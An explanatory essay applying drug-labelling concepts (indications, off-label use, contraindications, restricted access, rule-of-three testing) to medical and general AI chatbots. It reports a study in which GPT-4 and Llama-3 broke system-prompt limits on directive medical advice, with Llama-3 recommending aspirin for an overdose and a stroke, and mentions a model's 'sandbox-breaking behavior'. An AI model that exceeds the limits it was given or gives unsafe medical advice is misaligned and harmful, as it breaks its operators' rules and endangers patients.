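In August 2026, the FDA's device centre proposed a similar way to sort medical devices that use generative AI, which can produce open-ended text or images. One axis of its grid is how independently the software acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels: giving information without directing anyone, giving information that directs an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone. The other axis is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause, from limited to severe.

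The examples below are the FDA's. Most come from the summary in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with such applications.

| What the software does | How independently it acts | Position on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event | Informs without directing | Lowest on the activity axis |
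| Suggests hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Informs | Low consequence |
| Advises whether to go to hospital with chest pain | Directs an action | High consequence |
| Advises how to adjust long-acting insulin | Directs an action | High consequence |
| Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Acts alone | Lower consequence than the stroke example |
| Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke | Acts alone | Higher consequence than the strep example |

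The chest-pain and insulin programs only produce text, but the FDA places them high because a person who follows bad advice about chest pain or insulin could die. The FDA also judges how directive an output is by its substance. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), advice can become more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even without words such as "should", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. A conversation can start with general information and drift into instructions, so the FDA is considering whether to assess whole, realistic conversations.

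The FDA may rate software for patients as higher risk than software for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to any such presumption in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), pointing out that a tool that gives a patient information to discuss at a future visit is much less risky than one that recommends an immediate change in medication. This is a good reason to consider what happens between the software's output and the action, whoever the user is.

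The grid would help the FDA decide how much evidence to ask for. Software that is more independent, or more dangerous when wrong, would need more. The grid contains no failure rates. Covington notes that the FDA doesn't specify the level of scrutiny for each region of the grid, or how the regions relate to the three existing classes of device. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, finds a more basic gap. A company is supposed to derive its pass marks from the requirements it sets when designing the product, but the FDA doesn't discuss how to write those requirements for software with such varied outputs.

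A position on the grid would not be enough to set a tolerable failure rate anyway. In the break-even formula, both axes affect *h*, the average harm from an error, because a wrong output does more harm if it is serious and nobody catches it. But the tolerable rate also depends on *b*, the benefit of a correct answer, and on the comparator, neither of which is on the grid. The chest-pain chatbot therefore has the same position in the remote town as in the city, even though its tolerable failure rate may differ.

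The Chamber, which represents businesses including device makers, says manufacturers and reviewers have no consistent way to place a product on either axis. It also fears that sharp lines between categories would encourage companies to design around those lines instead of reducing risk.

The FDA may change all of this. Its web page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is for discussion only and isn't even draft guidance. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports in *GenAI* that the agency received more than 500 comments. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

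### A specimen indication with a failure rate

The invented figures for the chest-pain chatbot are enough to write an indication with a tolerable failure rate, such as the following one for the city.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Condition | New chest pain |
| Population | Adults who can describe their own symptoms in English |
| Conditions of use | The company's own app, running the version that was tested; it advises emergency care or an ordinary appointment and answers no other questions |
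| Comparator | The city's nurse phone line |
| Failure | Advising an ordinary appointment for someone who needed emergency care, as judged by doctors from later medical records |
| Tolerable failure rate | 5.4% of emergencies |
| Limit on false alarms | 20% of users who have no emergency |
| Groups to check separately | Women, people over 75 and people with diabetes, each compared with the nurses' results for the same group |

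The limit on missed emergencies needs a limit on false alarms, because a company could otherwise meet it by sending nearly everyone to hospital. The tolerable failure rate of 5.4% is based on the chatbot sending 180 of every 900 people without an emergency to hospital, compared with the nurses' 150. If it sent 200, 50 more than the nurses, the extra trips would count as one missed emergency, which would cancel the value of an immediate answer. The tolerable failure rate would then fall to 5%, the same as the nurses' rate.

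The remote town needs a separate indication because people there have no nurse line and decide for themselves. Suppose they stay at home in 20 of every 100 emergencies and make 100 needless trips for every 1,000 people with chest pain. The chatbot would cause 80 more needless trips, which count as 1.6 missed emergencies, and it would be no faster than their own judgement. The tolerable failure rate is therefore 20 − 1.6 = 18.4%. A version that missed 10% of emergencies would be acceptable in the town but not in the city, much as regulators approved natalizumab for one disease and refused it for another.

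The American Hospital Association says the route most AI devices take to the US market "caps the number of indications" a company can seek at once, according to the trade magazine 24x7. The association argues that this cap slows the adoption of software that keeps acquiring new uses.

### Off-label use

An indication limits what a company may claim for its drug, but it doesn't bind doctors. The FDA regulates the sale of drugs but not the practice of medicine, so an American doctor may prescribe an approved drug for a disease or age group, or at a dose, that isn't on the label. The company generally may not promote this off-label use.

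Off-label use is common. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, studied 160 drugs in the United States and estimated that 21% of their use in 2001 was off-label. About three quarters of that off-label use had little or no scientific support. But some off-label use is good medicine. For example, companies have tested few older drugs in children, and they have little reason to pay for a new application once a drug's patent has expired.

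In off-label use, a lack of strong evidence seems to matter more for safety than a lack of approval. Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues (2016), in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population*, followed about 46,000 patients in Quebec. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found a 44% higher rate of adverse events for off-label use than for approved use. But when strong evidence supported the off-label use, the rate was about the same as for approved use.

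Off-label prescribing is tolerable partly because a professional supervises the drug's use. The doctor knows the diagnosis and the patient's other medicines, can stop the treatment if it goes wrong, and can be sued or lose a licence for prescribing recklessly. A pharmacist provides a second check. A clinician using an AI tool in a hospital can supervise its use in the same way, but someone asking a chatbot about chest pain at home has no professional supervising.

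People already use chatbots widely for purposes that no regulator has assessed. Speakers at an FDA advisory meeting cited a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used language models had used one for mental health, according to MedTech Dive, a trade publication. Consumer chatbots have no label, so this isn't strictly off-label use. But it suggests that if a regulator approved a chatbot for one medical use and left it able to answer questions about others, people would use it for those too.

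### Telling a language model to stay within the rules

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether instructions alone could keep a language model within a permitted use. They took the limit from existing American law, under which decision-support software for professionals can avoid device regulation if, among other conditions, it supports their judgement and lets them review the basis for its recommendations. Software that gives a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction, especially in an emergency, is a device.

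The researchers tested 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. They told each model that it was a decision-support tool without FDA authorisation and that it must not replace or direct a professional's judgement, for example by giving specific treatment directives in an emergency. They made three requests in each of five medical fields. The first was about preventive care and the second about an emergency: cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke or an opioid overdose. In the third, they posed as an intern who didn't know what to do and pleaded for help.

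They repeated each set of requests five times, which gave 25 answers per model for each kind of request. Then they ran the test again with 48 examples of permitted and forbidden output, taken from the FDA's guidance. The table gives the share of final answers that contained forbidden output.

| Request | GPT-4, rules only | GPT-4, with examples | Llama-3, rules only | Llama-3, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
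| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

Neither the rules nor the examples reliably kept the models within their limits in an emergency, and the models exceeded them without being tricked. Many of the answers still recommended what a bystander should do, such as calling an ambulance, starting CPR or giving naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose. Someone might have died if a model had left out this advice to follow the rules, so the rules were a poor indication for those situations.

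Weissman and colleagues also judged all the recommendations to be clinically appropriate. This is hard to accept, because their own examples include Llama-3 recommending aspirin for an allergic reaction, a stroke and an opioid overdose. Aspirin does nothing for an overdose and can be dangerous in a stroke caused by bleeding, which a bystander might not know.

The study was small and the models are now old, so its percentages are weak evidence about current products. It also tested only written instructions, and a company building a medical application could add other controls. The researchers called for new methods to keep a model within an approved indication.

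### Whether software can refuse a use

In principle, an indication could limit use more effectively for AI than for drugs, because software can check what a user wants and decline, while a pill works the same way whoever swallows it. The study provides a small piece of evidence for this. In four answers about preventive care, Llama-3 started to give forbidden advice, then quickly replaced the text with an apology for being unable to help.

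A stronger approach is to prevent the language model from making the important decision. UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, follows up with patients between visits. Innolitics describes it as conversation on the outside and a fixed protocol on the inside. A user who steers such a program into an unusual conversation still can't get an unapproved treatment from it. The US health department told MedTech Dive in 2026 that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device, so the FDA may not count UpDoc as one.

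Disclaimers are much weaker and are disappearing. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found that 26.3% of language models' medical answers included a disclaimer in 2022, but only 0.97% did in 2025.

Refusal also has limits that better engineering won't entirely remove. The software usually can't verify a user's age or diagnosis, so a parent who has been refused may get an answer by asking again and describing the child's symptoms as their own. A program that refuses too readily also turns away people it was approved to help. The FDA's discussion paper would count both mistakes as failures in testing.

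The harm from refusals depends heavily on what users do next. Suppose 100,000 eligible adults in the city consult the chatbot each year, 10,000 of them with an emergency. Parents also ask about their children, 100 of whom have an emergency. The chatbot, which the company never tested on children, would miss 30% of their emergencies. It refuses 80% of the questions about children, but it mistakenly refuses 1% of the adults too, including 100 with an emergency.

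If the refusal connects people to the nurse line, the nurses miss 5% of emergencies. If it is only an apology, 20% of people with an emergency stay at home. By comparison, the chatbot would have missed 4% of emergencies among the adults.

| Effect of refusals per year | Connects to the nurse line | Only apologises |
|---|---|---|
| Missed emergencies avoided among children | 20 | 8 |
| Missed emergencies added among adults | 1 | 16 |
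| Overall | 19 fewer | 8 more |

The software recognises forbidden questions equally well in both columns, but its refusals prevent harm in one and cause it in the other. The specimen indication therefore needs limits on two errors, answering a forbidden question and refusing a permitted one. It should also require every refusal to direct the user to the nurse line.

The company should also be responsible for advice outside the chatbot's indication that gets past its restrictions. A doctor who prescribes a drug off-label makes that decision, and the manufacturer may never hear of it. But a chatbot's advice comes from the company's own product, usually running on the company's own servers, where staff could detect a pattern of use outside the indication. It would be reasonable to count such answers as product failures, even if the user ignored a warning to get them.

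## Contraindications, warnings and restricted access

Even within an approved use, a drug may be too dangerous for some patients, or safe only if patients have regular blood tests. Regulators handle these cases with warnings, boxed warnings, contraindications and restricted distribution, each of which has a rough equivalent for AI.

### Four kinds of restriction

A warning describes a serious harm, or a milder one that would affect a doctor's decisions. Nausea, for example, might need a warning on a hay fever drug but not on a cancer drug. The FDA's *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011) requires reasonable evidence, but not proof, that the drug causes the harm. A warning should give, where known, the rate of the harm, the patients most at risk and the steps that would prevent it. The guidance advises companies to avoid "use with caution"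 and words such as "rare" because they are too vague to help a doctor.

A boxed warning appears inside a black border at the top of a drug's full prescribing information and can't exceed 20 lines, according to the UConn School of Pharmacy. The FDA normally uses one when a harm is so serious, compared with the drug's benefit, that doctors must consider it before prescribing. It also uses one when doctors can prevent a serious harm by using the drug properly, or when the agency has restricted the drug's distribution.

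A contraindication is a situation in which nobody should use the drug because the risk "clearly outweighs any possible therapeutic benefit", according to the FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions about Labeling for Prescription Medicines*. The hazard must be known, not just theoretical, although animal studies or experience with similar drugs can be enough evidence. If a drug has no known contraindications, its label must state "None".

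Under restricted distribution, which the FDA imposed on natalizumab, only registered doctors, pharmacies and patients can get the drug. This is the only one of the four that can stop a doctor who wants to prescribe the drug anyway. American doctors may legally prescribe against a contraindication or a boxed warning, though doing so raises their risk of being sued, according to *whether it's legal to prescribe against a contraindication* from Pharmacist's Letter.

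For the chest-pain chatbot, the restrictions might look like this:

| Restriction | Version for the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Warning | A note beside the advice: "This app misses 4 in 100 emergencies, and more among people with diabetes" |
| Boxed warning | A screen before the first question: "If the pain is severe or you feel faint, call an ambulance now" |
| Contraindication | If someone has collapsed, the app stops asking questions and tells the user to call an ambulance |
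| Restricted distribution | Only clinics where a nurse reviews each conversation can offer the app |

### When no failure rate is low enough

A situation is contraindicated when no achievable failure rate would make the product worth using. This differs from a very strict limit, such as the insulin software's 1.2 dangerous overdoses per 100,000 doses, which a good enough product could meet.

Suppose someone opens the chest-pain chatbot because a relative has just collapsed. The right advice is always to call an ambulance, and 98 in 100 people would do that without the chatbot. Its questions delay the call by three minutes, which does as much harm as if ten more people in every 100 never called. The formula for the tolerable failure rate then gives 2 − 10 = −8 in 100, which means that even a chatbot that never made a mistake would do more harm than good here.

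Greater accuracy also may not help when a model predicts something other than what the decision depends on. Researchers studying pneumonia found that patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A model trained on those records, even a perfectly accurate one, would correctly predict that patients with asthma were likely to survive. A hospital that used it to decide who needed intensive care would turn away the patients whom intensive care had been saving.

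Other contraindications are temporary. The chest-pain chatbot would miss more emergencies among children than the nurses or even the parents would, so the company should exclude children for now. It could lift the exclusion if a later version did well enough.

The FDA's insistence on known hazards would be useful for AI too. A developer worried about lawsuits might tell users not to rely on its chatbot for any medical, legal or financial question. That would protect the developer, but users wouldn't learn which of those questions the chatbot answers badly.

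### Clozapine and its compulsory blood tests

Clozapine is a schizophrenia drug for severely ill people whom other drugs haven't helped. The Medical Letter (2025) reports that doctors generally consider it the most effective drug for schizophrenia, and that it reduces the risk of suicide more than other antipsychotics. But it can cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of white blood cells that can lead to fatal infections. The risk is greatest in the first 18 weeks and never completely disappears.

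American manufacturers of clozapine kept registries of patients' blood tests from the start, and the FDA set up a single programme in 2015. Prescribers, pharmacies and patients all had to enrol. Patients had blood tests weekly at first, then every two weeks and eventually monthly. Pharmacists had to check the results in a database before dispensing the drug, according to HealthDay's *FDA Makes Access to Clozapine Easier for Patients With Schizophrenia* (2025).

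The early registry seems to have saved many lives. Honigfeld and colleagues (1998) analysed its first five years, covering about 99,500 patients, and counted 382 cases of agranulocytosis, the most severe form of the shortage, and 12 deaths. From pre-registry rates, they would have expected 995 cases and up to 149 deaths. Because this was a comparison with earlier estimates rather than a trial, some of the improvement may have had other causes, such as better treatment of infections.

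The programme also kept some patients from getting the drug. At a public hearing in November 2024, patients and carers told the FDA that the programme could impede access to clozapine. The agency's advisers agreed that blood tests should continue but thought doctors no longer needed to report the results. The FDA stopped expecting anyone to take part from 24 February 2025 (FDA, *Frequently Asked Questions*) and formally ended the programme on 13 June. The boxed warning remains, and the FDA (2025) still recommends the same tests. It found that doctors now understand the risk better than they did in 1989, when it approved the drug. The prescriber alone now decides whether clozapine suits a patient (Kuntz, 2025, *FDA Officially Eliminates Clozapine REMS*).

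The FDA could believe the tests work and still end the programme, because making them compulsory helps only if it prevents harm that doctors wouldn't prevent anyway. As an invented example, suppose that testing all of 10,000 patients would prevent 20 deaths a year, and that the paperwork causes two deaths a year by keeping people off the drug. If doctors would test half their patients voluntarily, compulsory testing would save ten more lives, for a net gain of eight. If they would test 95% voluntarily, it would save only one more, for a net loss of one.

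The same reasoning applies to compulsory checks on AI. A hospital might program its dosing assistant to withhold a recommendation until a pharmacist has entered the patient's latest kidney test result. If records later show that pharmacists nearly always look at the result first, the hospital could replace the requirement with a warning and save time in emergencies.

### A prescription label for AI

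In 2024, the researchers Elaine Nsoesie and Marzyeh Ghassemi proposed "responsible use" labels for AI in health care, modelled on prescription drug labels. Ghassemi said in MIT News' *3 Questions* that the labels should make clear when, where and how a model is meant to be used.

| Part of the label | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| Approved usage | Tasks the developer has evaluated, such as suggesting billing codes from a doctor's notes |
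| Unapproved usage | Tasks the model could do but shouldn't, such as deciding which patients see a specialist |
| Ingredients | The data used to train the model, including when and where they come from |
| Completed studies | How the developer tested the model, and on whom |
| Potential side effects and adverse reactions | Known faults, such as a tendency to overbill for certain conditions |
| Warnings and precautions | Places or patients for which the model may work less well |

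The period the training data comes from matters because medical practice changes. A model trained on records from the Covid-19 pandemic may have learned practices that hospitals have since dropped. The place also matters, since models often do worse in hospitals unlike the one where they were trained. Ghassemi thinks time and place may be less informative for generative models, which can do many tasks, so the label has to be more explicit about approved and unapproved uses.

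Developers and the organisations that use their models would write the first version, and someone else would check its claims before anyone used the model on patients. Ghassemi suggested that agencies of the US health department could be involved. She also expects developers to choose their data more carefully if they know they will have to disclose them.

Such a label would be more useful for the chest-pain chatbot if it also gave the measured failure rate, the tolerable rate and the comparator. A hospital with an unusually good nurse line could then see that the tolerable rate didn't apply to it.

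In 2020, Duke University researchers published a label of this kind for Sepsis Watch, a model that warns of dangerous reactions to infection, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*. The label was for clinicians, and *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* criticises it for leaving out patients' perspectives. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, 33 of 42 heart patients thought labels would be necessary for AI tools used in their care, though some feared that labels would confuse people or oversimplify.

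*From assistance to autonomy* describes research in which details such as regulatory approval and performance raised patients' trust in AI heart devices by 14–19% and their willingness to use them by 13–18%. Greater trust isn't always good, because a contraindication should make people in the excluded group less willing to use a product. Researchers should therefore also test whether labels deter the people they are meant to deter.

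### Usage policies and system cards

AI developers already publish two documents that together contain some of the same kinds of information as a drug label. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model, and a system card reports how the developer tested the model and what the tests found.

| | Drug label | Usage policy | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Help doctors use the drug safely | Forbid harmful uses | Report capabilities and risks |
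| Likely readers | Doctors and pharmacists | Business customers and their lawyers | Researchers, journalists and large customers |
| Who approves the wording | The FDA | The developer | The developer |
| Enforcement | Lawsuits, professional discipline and, for a few drugs, restricted supply | Automatic blocks and loss of access | None on users |

Usage policies mostly protect other people from the user, whereas a contraindication usually protects the person taking the drug. For example, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* forbids even approved security experts to use its models for extortion, election interference or denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. Someone deciding whether a chatbot is safe for a 12-year-old with chest pain needs to know about the risks to the child, which a list of forbidden uses doesn't cover.

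A system card is closer to the part of a drug label that describes clinical trials, and few ordinary users are likely to read it. The developer also has much more freedom over its contents than a drug company has over a label. The FDA won't approve a drug until the agency and the company agree on the label's wording, and the company must correct the label if new evidence makes it inaccurate. The label's first page lists recent major changes with their dates. OpenAI could change the hallucination rate in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra within hours.

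### One model, two sets of rules

The closest AI equivalent of restricted distribution is Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

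Fable's safeguards include classifiers, programs that check for dangerous requests. They block high-risk security tasks, such as writing code to exploit a flaw, and most biology research, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. A less capable model usually answers instead (Claude Opus 4.8 for security, Opus 5 for biology). People whose harmless questions are blocked therefore still get some help, much as the chest-pain chatbot's refusals did less harm when they connected people to a nurse.

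Security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access, which cover Mythos and some other models:

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 |
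| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

Individuals must show government identification, and organisations must prove they exist and describe their security work. Red Team applicants also need background checks on staff and evidence of their expertise. Anthropic and the US government review applications for Specialized access together. Anthropic normally stores users' data to look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

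This resembles the clozapine programme, which also uses enrolment, records and conditional supply. The main difference is that a patient who takes clozapine risks their own health, whereas a criminal who used Mythos to attack a hospital would harm people who had never agreed to the risk. A survey of Mythos users therefore couldn't settle how many such attacks would be tolerable.

Pogorelec reports that Anthropic's large business customers can also use Mythos without joining the programme, through Claude Security. This product scans their code for flaws and tracks whether they have fixed them. Drug regulators do something similar when they restrict a drug to infusion centres, where patients receive it but can't take a bottle home.

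Anthropic has changed its access rules quickly. In April 2026, it previewed Mythos to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*. Less than three months later, it released Fable 5 to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Users then lost access until the White House cleared both models after reviewing their cybersecurity risks, according to Ticong's *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* (2026).

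The blocks have also become less frequent. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said that the first version would sometimes catch harmless requests, with less than 5% of sessions affected. In August, Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Fable 5.2 then had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early tests, and Anthropic described Fable 5.2's safeguards as equally robust.

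These changes may well be improvements, since false alarms delay useful research. But the number of blocks also falls if a classifier starts to miss dangerous requests. To tell the difference, outsiders would need the share of dangerous requests that get through, measured the same way before and after each change. The specimen indication for the chest-pain chatbot had limits on both kinds of error for the same reason.

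### Do warnings change what people do?

A warning helps only if people act on it sensibly, and boxed warnings have a mixed record. In 2004, the FDA ordered one for antidepressants because trials had found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour among children and teenagers who took them. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014) examined records from 11 American health plans in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior*. Compared with the earlier trend, antidepressant use among teenagers fell by about 31% after the warnings and heavy news coverage. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the researchers used as a sign of suicide attempts, rose by about 22%, while deaths by suicide did not change.

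Doctors clearly responded to the warning. Researchers disagree about whether patients were better off, partly because many poisonings aren't suicide attempts and other things changed in the same years. But the case is a reason to measure outcomes for the people a warning deters as well as those it protects.

Medical chatbots usually warn users with a disclaimer. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* put 500 medical questions to every model, three times each, and found that disclaimers had almost disappeared by 2025. The average disclaimer rate was 26.3% for 2022, 12.4% for models from 2023 and 7.5% for those from 2024. The 2022 figure is weak because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the decline among later models is still large.

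The disclaimers were also oddly distributed. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health, but in only 13.7% of those about emergencies and 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a wrong answer could poison someone.

However, the study counted only statements that the model was not a doctor or couldn't replace one. It didn't count advice to see a doctor, which is arguably more useful. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) put 227 real patients' questions to four models and found that 97% of the answers advised seeing a professional, more forcefully in more urgent cases.

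Other studies found very different rates. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested models on low back pain and found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to written questions but only 28% of answers about images. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy* found them in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays, whereas the 2025 analysis found them in at most 11.7% of GPT-4o's answers about mammograms. These differences suggest that the rate depends heavily on the wording of the question and the definition of a disclaimer, so the claim that disclaimers have vanished is too strong.

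A high rate isn't necessarily good either. Reis and colleagues judged that a third of their patients needed only online advice at first, yet three of the four models told most of those patients to see a professional. Users who get the same advice for a rash and a heart attack may learn to ignore it. None of these studies measured whether anyone went to a doctor.

The wording of a warning may affect how well it works. Across two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, warning labels reduced people's belief in misleading AI-generated images and their willingness to share them, but labels that only disclosed that AI had made the image didn't necessarily reduce sharing. If warnings about medical advice work the same way, "I am an AI" would influence users less than "this app misses 4 in 100 heart attacks".

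### A user in a mental-health crisis

A doctor can often identify a patient's contraindications. A psychiatrist who suspects that someone is suicidal, for example, can watch their face, read their history, ask directly and call a colleague. A chatbot usually has only the user's words, and people in a crisis may write about something unrelated, such as homework or a recipe.

Suppose a general chatbot has a million users a week, of whom 1,000 are in a suicidal crisis, a rate roughly in line with OpenAI's published estimates for ChatGPT. A detector that recognises 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 900 people in crisis and 9,990 who aren't. Only about one flagged user in 12 would be in crisis, because there are 999 other users for every one in crisis.

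If the chatbot ended the conversation after every flag, it would abandon 900 people in crisis and cut off nearly 10,000 others who weren't. If it called the police, it would send them to thousands of homes where nobody was in danger. It would be better to start as the psychiatrist does, by asking users whether they are in crisis. If 80% of the people in crisis said yes, along with 5% of the others, the chatbot would have 720 real cases and about 500 false ones. It could then give those 1,220 users a crisis line and encourage them to call someone they trust. It would still miss 280 people in crisis, the 100 whom the detector overlooked and the 180 who denied it.

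The response should depend on how likely the detector is to be right and how much harm a false alarm would do. Even a weak suspicion justifies asking a kind question, because it takes an unaffected user only a few seconds to answer. Contacting a relative or the emergency services without permission can destroy a user's trust or put them in danger at home, so it needs much stronger evidence and probably a human decision.

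A company can apply the contraindication to particular responses, such as describing methods of suicide, agreeing that the user's situation is hopeless or continuing a role-play about death. These responses have no benefit that could justify the risk to someone in crisis. Treating the whole conversation as contraindicated would be wrong, because the FDA's test is whether the risk outweighs any potential benefit to any patient, and someone alone at night might benefit from a chatbot that listens and helps them reach a crisis line.

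Such a rule still depends on recognising the crisis, unless the company forbids those responses for everyone. A general ban would be reasonable for detailed descriptions of methods, which few users need. Banning fiction about death would be a greater loss, because novelists and grieving people have good reasons to write it.

The detector could work better if it read a user's earlier conversations, since a gradual change may reveal more than a single message does. But the company would then have to keep a record of people's worst moments, which hackers could steal or a court could demand. Anthropic already stores Fable conversations for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2* page. But if users knew that a company was watching for signs of despair, some would stop mentioning it, and the detector would miss more cases.

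The company can estimate its false-alarm rate within days by having trained staff review a sample of flagged conversations. The miss rate is much harder to estimate, because the company would have to find people in crisis whom its detector missed.

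## How much testing before release can prove

The chest-pain chatbot missed four of the 100 emergencies in its test, which is below the 5.4% limit set for the city, but 100 emergencies are too few to be sure that its true miss rate is below the limit. If the true rate were 8.9%, the chatbot would still have about a 5% chance of missing four or fewer. If it kept missing 4%, the company would need about 750 emergencies to show with 95% confidence that the true rate was below the limit.

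When failures are rare, a test may not contain any, and the company has to work out what a clean result proves.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of cases, and each case is independent of the others. The chance that one case goes well is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* cases all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians look for the value of *p* at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

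(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs 30,000 trials without a failure. These rates are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower.

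A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so a company that finds one failure in 300 trials can claim only that the failure rate is below 1.6%. Fixing that fault and rerunning the same 300 cases doesn't restore the 1% claim, because success on cases the developers have already worked on is weak evidence about new ones.

The email assistant, with a limit of 12%, needs about 25 clean drafts. The insulin software, with a limit of 1.2 dangerous overdoses per 100,000 doses, needs 250,000 clean doses. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of RAND calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's cars have now driven almost that far, but only by carrying passengers.

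### Why drugs go on sale with rare harms unknown

Drug trials are far too small to find rare harms. The ICH, a body in which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, set out the usual numbers of patients in its guideline *E1* (1994), which covers drugs taken long-term for conditions that aren't life-threatening.

| Length of treatment | Patients | Highest rate of a harm that a clean result leaves plausible |
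|---|---|---|
| Any, including short | About 1,500 | 1 in 500 |
| Six months | 300–600 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 |
| One year | At least 100 | 3 in 100 |

The guideline itself uses the rule of three. If none of the 100 patients has a serious adverse event during the year, the true rate is unlikely to exceed 3%. Under the guideline, trials aren't expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000.

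Regulators accept that trials can miss rare harms, partly because many of those harms wouldn't change their decision. As patients weighed it, natalizumab's benefit justified up to 12 cases of PML per 1,000 patients. Finding no cases among 250 patients would support a rate below that, but only if they took the drug for long enough for PML to develop, and natalizumab's first trials were too short.

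Larger trials also delay good drugs. The delay is longer if the harm, such as a heart attack, can happen without the drug, because researchers then have to compare two groups. If one untreated person in 1,000 has a heart attack during the trial and the drug doubles that risk, researchers need about 23,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

When the users are healthy, regulators sometimes insist on a trial of that size. RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, went on sale in the United States in 1998. Its manufacturer withdrew it the next year because it caused a dangerous bowel blockage in roughly one infant in 10,000. The maker of a later vaccine, RotaTeq, then ran a trial with about 70,000 infants, half of whom received it.

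### One in 10,000 among a billion users

Suppose testers simulate 30,000 users for a week each and find no serious failures. That result supports a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 per user per week. If the true rate is that high, a product with 50,000 users will have about five serious failures each week, and a chatbot with a billion users will have 100,000 a week, or about 5.2 million a year. To show before release that there would be fewer than one serious failure a week across a billion users, testers would need three billion simulated user-weeks without one.

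The number of users doesn't by itself change the tolerable failure rate, because the benefits grow along with the harms. But wrongly approving a chatbot does much more damage if a billion people use it than if 1,000 do. Evidence of failures also arrives much faster with a billion users, though this helps only if somebody recognises them. A billion users would experience about 600 of these failures in the first hour, whereas doctors took more than two years to find the first cases of PML.

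### Cheap tests and their weaknesses

A developer can run 30,000 test conversations overnight without a wrong answer hurting anyone. It can also test an old version and a new one on exactly the same cases, which a drug trial cannot do with patients.

Grading is the expensive part. If a doctor needs five minutes per conversation, 30,000 conversations take 2,500 hours, so developers often use another language model instead. But if that model misses half of the failures, finding none in 30,000 conversations supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 5,000. Developers can estimate how many failures the grader misses by having doctors check a sample of answers, including some that the grader passed.

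The rule of three also holds only if test cases are a random sample of real use, and test prompts rarely are. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's users write in a language that the testers left out. The 30,000 clean conversations provide no evidence about how often the chatbot fails those users. In the worst case it fails all of them, and the overall failure rate is 5%, about 500 times the rate the test seemed to support.

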